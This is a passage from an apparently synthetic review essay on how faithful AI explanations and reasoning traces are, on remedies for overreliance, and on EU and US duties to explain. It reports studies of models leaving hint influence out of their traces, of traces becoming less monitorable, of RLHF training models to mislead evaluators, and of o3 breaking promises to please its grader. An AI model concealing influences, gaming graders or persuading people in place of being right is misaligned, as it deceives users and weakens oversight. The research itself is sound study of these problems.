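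Some of the "influenced" answers may also have changed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A model whose answers vary among four options will sometimes choose the hinted one by chance, and in that case its trace should not attribute the answer to the hint. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to write more faithful traces, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match with the hint is much less likely.

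Users may not see the trace, and those who read only the final answer will miss most acknowledgements of the hint. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Models almost never acknowledged the hint in the answer but not in the trace, according to Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). Young describes the omission from final answers as suppression, which is too strong, since a model that wasn't asked what influenced it might just leave the hint out.

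### Preferences buried in emails

A user's own opinion, which an AI assistant might find in their messages or files, is a more realistic influence than a planted professor. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such opinions on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model had access to evidence of the user's politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or through a tool the model had apparently used.

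The researchers looked for traces that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than looking for any mention of the user's views. On every model, such statements were rarer when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also rarer when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

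Here too, some answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, since each question had two sides and only 43% to 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, which helps but doesn't rule out chance.

Telling the models to name their sources didn't reliably help. The gap between user messages and tools narrowed for seven models, but for four of them this was mainly because their traces became less open about preferences in the user's message.

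Reading the traces also did little to help a second AI system, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would have picked out the tailored one 71% to 73% of the time. Access to the trace contributed only 1 or 2 percentage points of this when the preference came in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained 2 to 3 points from the trace in every condition.

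### What a missing reason does and does not show

When reasoning traces have a low faithfulness rate, a factor that a trace leaves out may still have driven the model's answer. For example, gender may have decided a loan rejection even if the trace never mentions it. A bar chart of feature importance can also hide the role of gender. Slack and colleagues and Aïvodji and colleagues show that a provider with a stake in the outcome can make feature-based and similar methods give innocuous explanations of biased models.

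But a low faithfulness rate doesn't show that the stated reasons are false or that the model is trying to hide something. It also doesn't show how often hidden influence occurs, because it covers only the answers that the hint changed. Hints changed about 22% of Seed-1.6-Flash's answers and 45% of those of Qwen3.5-27B, another model in Young's study. Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher faithfulness rate, at 68.3%, but multiplying each model's influence rate by its share of unfaithful traces shows that a user would meet an unacknowledged influence on roughly 14% of hinted questions with either model.

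A high rate is limited evidence as well, because a planted hint tests for only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three kinds and a test for each:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The model may need to write a trace to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can test for this by altering or deleting parts of the trace and seeing how the answer changes.
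- The trace may carry hidden information in its exact wording. If so, a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning should make the model less accurate.

Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports results from a full set of these tests.

### Incomplete explanations that still help

An explanation can leave things out and still tell people something true about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. Their score is

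(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If an observer predicts 75% of answers correctly without explanations and 82% with them, the score is 7/25, or 28%, which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations removed.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases on topics such as heart disease and income. The explanations helped in predicting every model's answers, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This partly answers the worry raised in *ALMANACS* that an explanation could help people predict a model just by giving good reasons for the right answer. If the explanations helped only in that way, those written by stronger models should have helped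 more.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Such cases were not typical, though. In the income task, changes in sex or race were no more likely than other changes to produce misleading explanations, while changes in education were more likely to. The observers were language models, so the study doesn't show that people would predict any better.

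Traces should be most informative when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. For example, if a hint gives the answer only as the result of a long multiplication, a model that can't do the multiplication internally has to write it down, and anyone reading the trace will see that it used the hint. Altering the trace can show whether the answer depends on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into traces and found that the trace's influence on the answer depends on how hard the task is.

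Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with several families of hints that needed decoding. Models followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time for every combination of model and hint family, including on hints they could have decoded without writing out any reasoning. Nobody told the models to conceal anything, so the results describe their ordinary behaviour and not what they could do if they had a motive to hide their reasoning.

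This defence of traces will weaken as models need them less. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with its earlier models. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its trace. Astra can also do a much wider range of tasks without a trace. OpenAI says its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so users may see a smaller change in ordinary use. Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its traces are still legible and informative.

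Even today's models may not need a reasoning trace for many of the decisions that people make with AI advice. Weighing eleven facts about a loan applicant takes far less step-by-step computation than solving a hard mathematics problem, so these models could probably decide first and write the reasons afterwards.

### Training on what people approve of

Explanations might also become more persuasive without anyone intending it, because many developers train models on human ratings, and raters can reward only what seems right to them. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to score well on the predictions.

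In an invented example, a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. If it learns to defend wrong answers so well that raters approve 64% of them, its overall approval rises to 77% with no gain in accuracy. To reach 77% by being right more often, it would have to be right 74% of the time. When a task is hard, a model may learn to argue more persuasively much more easily than it learns to give better answers.

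In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and to write computer programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people checked the programs.

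They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
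| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, they defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

These effects are large, but a later critique casts doubt on how far they apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It learned to give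 convincing answers because it could hardly learn to give correct ones.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming version. Wen's team told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. But the Wen team's paper doesn't say this, and evaluators who can consult the passage have more information than a reward model that can't.

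The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when neither it nor its judge can tell what is true, but weak evidence about training where both have the facts. The risk still matters for explanations because people often ask AI for advice on questions they can't check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of responses with a top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common. The bank paltered when it gave a rejected woman accurate reasons but left out her gender.

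Newer evidence suggests that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

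| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The model sometimes made the choice explicit in its traces, so reading them would have exposed some of this behaviour.

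This study doesn't show that models learn to persuade people, because the grader was an automated process and the outcome was a broken promise rather than a misleading explanation. But if training rewards explanations that people rate highly, the same tendency would favour whatever earns high ratings, faithful or not.

### Training for solutions that are easy to check

If training on approval can make explanations more persuasive, training on checkability might make them more useful. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round of training had two stages:

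1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover practised two roles. In its helpful role, it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did so.

The next verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, so the prover had to find subtler errors to fool it.

The researchers also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. A model trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, which were largely unintelligible late in training. With the prover and verifier, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and right much more often, though less often than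 those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

This training aims to produce solutions that people can check, whether or not they show how the model found the answer. That is probably the better aim for someone deciding whether to accept one piece of advice, as Fok and Weld's example of the mathematician's proof suggests. But it won't help an auditor who needs to know whether a lending model uses gender.

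One risk of the method is that the model practises writing convincing wrong solutions as well as checkable ones, because the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions. People seemed to get worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the loss of accuracy by training a separate "translator" model to rewrite the solver model's solutions in a form that is easier to check. The solver doesn't change, so it stays as accurate as before. The paper leaves large-scale tests with human readers to future work.

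Both methods need problems with known answers, so they suit school mathematics better than lending. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Both methods also use a small model in place of a human checker. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped their small verifier also helped people, and the same may not be true in other tasks.

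*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that simulated readers can perform very differently from real ones. Participants judged whether a text was written by a person or an AI. With the original explanations, a language model standing in for a participant got 76.4% right, while real people did little better than chance. When the researchers trained the explanations using a simulator built from people's actual decisions, participants got 63.8% right. None of the five other kinds of explanation they tested raised accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

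## Evidence from deployed systems and legal duties to explain

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers chose the cases, the advice and the explanations. Researchers know much less about the explanations that companies give to real users, partly because there have been few to study. In 2023, Greene and colleagues wrote that explanations for consumers were still rare, despite years of research and growing pressure from regulators.

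### Facebook's reasons for showing an advert

Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this ad?" and read a short notice. Outsiders can't normally check these notices, because only Facebook and the advertiser know how the advertiser chose its audience. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) became advertisers themselves. In 96 experiments, they aimed ads at particular users and compared the notices those users received with the targeting they had chosen. They also collected 26,000 ads and notices over five months from 35 people who had installed a browser extension.

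The notices left out much of the targeting information. When the researchers targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, the notice mentioned only instant messaging. Demographic facts took priority over interests, and interests over behaviour. When several facts were of the same type, the notice showed the one that applied to the most people. If the advertiser had used information from a data broker, the notice named the broker but didn't reveal whether the information concerned the user's income, home or something else.

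An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a common one. For example, if a lender targeted an advert at people interested in both debt relief and music, the notice would probably mention only music, which would be accurate but almost useless to the person reading it.

Some notices were also misleading. Location always appeared as a possible reason, even when the researchers had not specified one.

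Andreou and colleagues accept that a short explanation has to leave things out and may be better as a result. But showing the fact that applies to the most users is hard to defend, because it usually explains the least about why that particular user saw the advert.

The audit tested whether the notices were accurate and complete. It didn't measure their effect on people, so it doesn't show that anyone trusted an advert more after reading one. The audit is also old, and privacy rules such as Apple's App Tracking Transparency have since pushed Facebook towards using its own AI to find an advert's audience. A researcher who places an advert today knows what she asked for but not why the AI picked a particular user, so the same audit would reveal less.

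An outsider couldn't use this method to check the reasons US lenders give for refusing credit, because she can't set the true reasons in advance. She would need access to the lender's model.

In hospitals and workplaces, measuring whether explanations help people catch errors is difficult mostly because it takes so much effort. Researchers would have to compare staff who see explanations with staff who don't, over months of ordinary work, and count the errors each group catches. The medical experiments described earlier used prepared cases in short sessions. The innovation-screening experiment came closer to normal work because it used real competition entries, but it was still a study arranged by researchers. Companies that run AI assistants can see whether users accept an answer after reading the reasons for it, but they often can't tell whether the answer was right. None of this evidence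 shows how often explanations in daily use help people catch errors or how often they hide errors.

### When the explainer benefits from agreement

A company that explains its own system usually gains when people accept the explanation. A lender gets fewer complaints, and a software vendor keeps its customers. Bordt and colleagues argue that the law tends to demand explanations in these situations, while most technical research assumes that the company and the people receiving the explanation want the same thing.

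They also question the comparison with human advisers. People come to trust an adviser's reasons partly because they can check those reasons over time and partly because the adviser has a reputation to lose. A rejected loan applicant typically gets one explanation and never deals with the lender again, so the lender loses little by giving a poor explanation.

The lender can also choose among many explanations. On a German credit data set with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. In another test, they compared explanations of a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate with explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels. The two sets were hard to tell apart, which suggests that an explanation can look normal even if the model has learned nothing.

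Bordt and colleagues count a firm that builds a skin cancer tool for doctors as cooperative, since the firm and the doctors both want correct diagnoses. This is mostly right, but the firm also wants doctors to keep using its tool, so it may prefer explanations that lead them to overrule the tool less often. Much professional advice probably falls between cooperation and conflict.

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, simulated how many decisions a dishonest explainer could justify. They used records from Broward County, Florida, where a commercial system called COMPAS had given courts predictions of reoffending. From 4,937 past cases, they collected simple facts such as "people with this charge and this many juvenile convictions reoffend less often than average". Each fact had to be statistically significant, and none could mention race, sex or age.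 They then checked whether at least one fact supported the decision in each of 1,235 other defendants' cases.

| Decision system | Decisions with a supporting fact |
|---|---|
| Always right | 91.7% |
| COMPAS's own predictions | 91.5% |
| Ranks defendants by race | 88.2% |
| Random | 83.2% |

In 68% of cases, the explainer could justify either decision. A defendant with several past convictions and a minor current charge might belong to one group that reoffends more than average and another that reoffends less. Public records would confirm both facts, so the explainer could cite whichever one suited the decision. Testing so many groups also produces some differences by chance, and the defendant doesn't know how many tests the explainer ran.

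A defendant who sees only her own case therefore has almost no way to tell a perfect system from a deliberately racist one. Pooling many cases helps less than one might expect. Justifications for the racist system often contradicted its other decisions, but so did those for COMPAS, because short, simple reasons always have exceptions.

The clearest warning sign came from a test that an auditor could run without any official explanation. Zhou and Joachims measured how often a justification matched the decisions in all the cases it fitted. When they allowed justifications to mention race, this rate rose from 62% to 92% for the racist system, but only from 67% to 69% for COMPAS.

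This supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to examiners. To check whether an explanation matches a system, an examiner must be able to run cases through the system and see its decisions. An examiner who can do that might as well ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by changing an applicant's gender.

However, Zhou and Joachims assumed that people would be satisfied with any reason that was simple, true and relevant to their case. No real defendant judged the justifications, and some would surely ask why the court cited those two facts and not others.

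Explanations also have uses besides auditing. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* surveys arguments that people need explanations to stand up for themselves, and that decisions made without explanations lack legitimacy or fail to respect people's autonomy. A rejected applicant can't run test cases on the lender's model, so the lender's reasons may be all she has. Even a partial reason helps if it contains a mistake she can spot, such as a payment recorded as missed that she made. Zhou and Joachims agree that explanations given in good faith may benefit individuals.

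This reply seems right, but it applies only to people who find a mistake. Someone who reads a sensible, accurate reason and finds no mistake has learned very little about whether the decision was fair.

Explanations can also shift blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations help designers escape responsibility. If a lender tells a rejected applicant to raise her income, she might seem responsible for the next refusal, even if the model was badly designed. Babic and Cohen (2023) go further and call explainable AI "fool's gold" for regulators. They want regulators to openly weigh the accuracy of complex models against the clarity of simple ones instead.

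### The EU ruling on credit scores

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, citing an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. This seemed to contradict the assessment, which had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

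The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" rules out a plausible account of some other calculation. If the real assessment differed from the one the firm had described to her, the firm also had to explain how it reached the real one.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. In principle, then, the ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable.

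The ruling is less demanding about proof that the explanation is accurate. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had suggested giving the customer the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check the explanation herself. The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's suggestions. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This gives someone outside the company a chance to compare the explanation with the model, but the ruling doesn't set out a test for doing so.

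The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt and colleagues could produce more than 100 versions of one for each person. A lender could choose which change to emphasise, but it couldn't completely hide its use of gender, because people must be able to understand which of their data the system used.

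The case also gives some support to the view that flawed explanations are worth having. The information the customer received seems to have been wrong, and the contradiction gave the Austrian court a reason to doubt it. But few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as she did. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

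This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. If a loan officer weighs the AI's advice and makes up her own mind, the right probably doesn't apply.

### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also covers decisions that people make with AI help. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of these duties in July 2026.

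| Article | Main effect | Must the explanation be faithful? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bans harmful manipulation | Requires no explanation, but could ban a deceptive one | 2 February 2025 |
| 13 | Makes output interpretable to the organisation using the system | Not explicitly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Lets human overseers understand and override the system | Not explicitly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
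| 86 | Lets affected people ask for an explanation | Not explicitly | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |

For Articles 13 and 14, the earlier date applies to uses such as lending and hiring, and the later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm to them or another person. A tool that used false reasons to steer loan officers into refusing good applicants might therefore break the law, even though the officers lose nothing.

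Most of the steering described in earlier sections would be harder to catch. A true but selective explanation may not count as deceptive, and it may be impossible to show that a particular applicant would have got the loan if the officer had seen a different bar chart. It is also unclear whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if the system became persuasive through training on people's approval.

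Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must be correct and clear. But the Article qualifies its references to information that helps explain an output with "where applicable", so it doesn't clearly require an explanation of each decision. Bordt and colleagues similarly read the 2021 draft as requiring transparency but arguably not explanations.

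Article 14 comes closest to addressing overreliance. It requires that systems allow human overseers to interpret output correctly, disregard it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A badly unfaithful explanation would presumably prevent correct interpretation. But the Article doesn't require anyone to measure whether an explanation helps overseers catch errors. A provider could add written explanations like those in the mole experiment, which made people follow wrong advice more often, and plausibly cite them as evidence of compliance.

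Many existing systems may remain exempt from these duties for years. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the organisation that made the decision must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover AI safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides it. It is therefore most useful to people whose cases a human decided with AI help, such as a loan applicant refused by an officer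 who had read the system's recommendation.

It is unclear when the Article 86 right to an explanation takes effect. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date stayed in August 2026, and the amendment didn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify lending and hiring systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then. The exemption for older systems could weaken the right further.

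Article 86 also does not specify what makes an explanation "meaningful". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition also applies to the AI Act. If courts agree, explanations under Article 86 would also have to describe what the system actually did. BEUC wants EU guidelines that make explanations meaningful and actionable and connect them to enforcement and redress.

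The amendment is stricter about what companies tell regulators. The EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to explain their AI systems and give it access to them, and can fine a company that responds with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Access lets the office test decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, but an applicant who receives a misleading explanation has no comparable power.

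### Reasons for credit denials in the United States

US law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal ones. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the complexity of a lender's algorithm doesn't excuse it from these requirements.

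This is a real but limited duty of faithfulness. The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. "Length of credit history" could be an accurate reason and still leave the applicant unsure whether two more years would be enough.

The commentary also allows more than one way of picking the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short compared with either people who only just passed or all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, as in this invented example.

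| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Compared with people who just passed, she falls 15 points short on income and 10 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls 12 points short on income and 20 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Bordt and colleagues found the same problem with SHAP, where changing the comparison group could move nearly all of the weight from one feature to another.

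With only two factors, the lender could list both. A modern credit model may use hundreds, so the choice of comparison group could decide which four factors the applicant sees. Every reason on either list would be accurate, and the applicant wouldn't know the other list existed.

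## Experiments on ways to reduce blind agreement

The laws on explanations don't require anyone to test whether reviewers catch more errors, but researchers have run that test on several remedies for blind agreement. Some remedies make people think before they accept advice. Others change what people see, divide the work between person and machine, warn people about errors, or add a second AI that criticises the first.

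A remedy can look effective just because it makes people reject more advice, both right and wrong. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, and a new screen makes her reject a random third of the advice she would have accepted. She now accepts 60% of right advice and 47% of wrong advice. Her overreliance has fallen by 23 points, but she has become worse at telling right advice from wrong.

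A better measure is the acceptance gap, the share of right advice a person accepts minus the share of wrong advice she accepts. The reviewer's gap has narrowed from 20 points to 13, and a gap of zero would mean that she couldn't tell right advice from wrong. By this measure, simple warnings and debates between AI systems have the most encouraging results, though warnings worked in only some experiments. Forcing people to think often lowers agreement without widening the gap, and showing separate verdicts from each data source raises agreement. The evidence on the other remedies is mixed or inconclusive.

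### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that stops people from accepting advice automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on a nutrition task with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with advice that simply came with an explanation, but people disliked them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

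Later results have been weaker. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the dermatology experiment, diagnosing before seeing the advice made little difference to people's accuracy.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a different kind of forcing and two other remedies. The 400 participants answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The LSAT advice was right about half the time and always came with a supporting explanation. One group saw only this advice, a second also saw a disclaimer, and a third saw the advice with the model's less certain words highlighted. The fourth saw an explanation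 that argued for an answer without stating it.

The table covers the LSAT cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice shown | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

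Leaving out the answer significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice on the LSAT. Acceptance of right advice also fell, but that could be due to chance. On the jars, people had to do the last step of the arithmetic to find out what the AI recommended, and many apparently didn't do it. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was good and from 85% to 57% when it was bad. People who had to work out the answer also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw ordinary advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

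Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. On the LSAT, leaving out the answer lowered acceptance of right advice by 8 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 19. Even if everyone who rejected wrong advice had the right answer, this would raise accuracy only if the AI was right in fewer than about 70% of disagreements. The real threshold is lower, because each question has five options and people who reject a wrong answer often keep another wrong one. That may be why none of the remedies differed significantly from ordinary advice in accuracy.

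### Replacing the recommendation with evidence

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, an approach in which AI systems help people weigh the options without necessarily recommending one. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as presenting competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each. A loan officer might see the evidence for repayment and for default, without a verdict to accept blindly.

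Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses the weight of evidence, a standard measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

weight = log [*P*(fact | hypothesis is true) / *P*(fact | hypothesis is false)].

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default have no credit history, compared with 10% of those who repay. A missing credit history then has a weight of log 3, or 1.10, in favour of default. If 40% of defaulters and 60% of repayers have a steady job, a steady job has a weight of log ⅔, or −0.41, which counts against default. If the two facts are independent within each group, their weights add up to 0.69, so together they double the odds of default.

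In Le and colleagues' experiments, people were more accurate and relied less on the AI with this approach than with recommendations or with explanations alone, but they were slightly more likely to under-rely on it than people who saw recommendations. Rejecting advice at random would normally raise accuracy only if the AI were usually wrong, so the improvement probably reflects better judgement.

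However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants saw the evidence only if they asked for it, and they made limited use of it. Evaluative AI gives people no verdict to copy, but they can still ignore the evidence. The provider also chooses which evidence to show.

### Putting the sources on the same screen

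This kind of remedy should suit fact-checking, because a document can often settle whether a claim is true. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts, half of them wrong, on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, people could open two source documents on the same screen before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

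Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. This suggests that even having to open another page discourages checking.

Participants accepted 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, a gap of almost 38 percentage points. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully. But every participant had that access, so the results can't show how much it helped. The gap might have been nearly as wide without the evidence, since people also saw how certain the AI was.

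In the experiment, explanations made people less likely to check the documents. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents. But a misleading summary could do more damage if it also discouraged people from opening the originals.

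The drawback was that people sent about 27% of the right verdicts for more research. That might be acceptable at a newspaper checking a few important claims, but it would create a lot of work for a team checking thousands.

Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat the sources as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to judge the sources anyway and took statistics as a sign of credibility, so someone could try to steer them by choosing documents full of numbers.

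### Splitting advice by data source

An AI that values used cars from photographs and specifications could show a separate verdict based on each. If the verdicts differed, a buyer would have a reason to look more closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea in the used-car experiment that also tested written explanations.

The separate verdicts made people worse at catching errors. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, while acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%. Both changes were statistically significant. The gap between acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice hardly changed, from 11.7 points to 10.5, so people had become more willing to agree whether the advice was right or wrong.

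The effect came entirely from cases where the two verdicts matched. In those cases, people overrode wrong advice 37.5% of the time when they saw only the overall verdict and 25.0% of the time when they also saw the two matching verdicts. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

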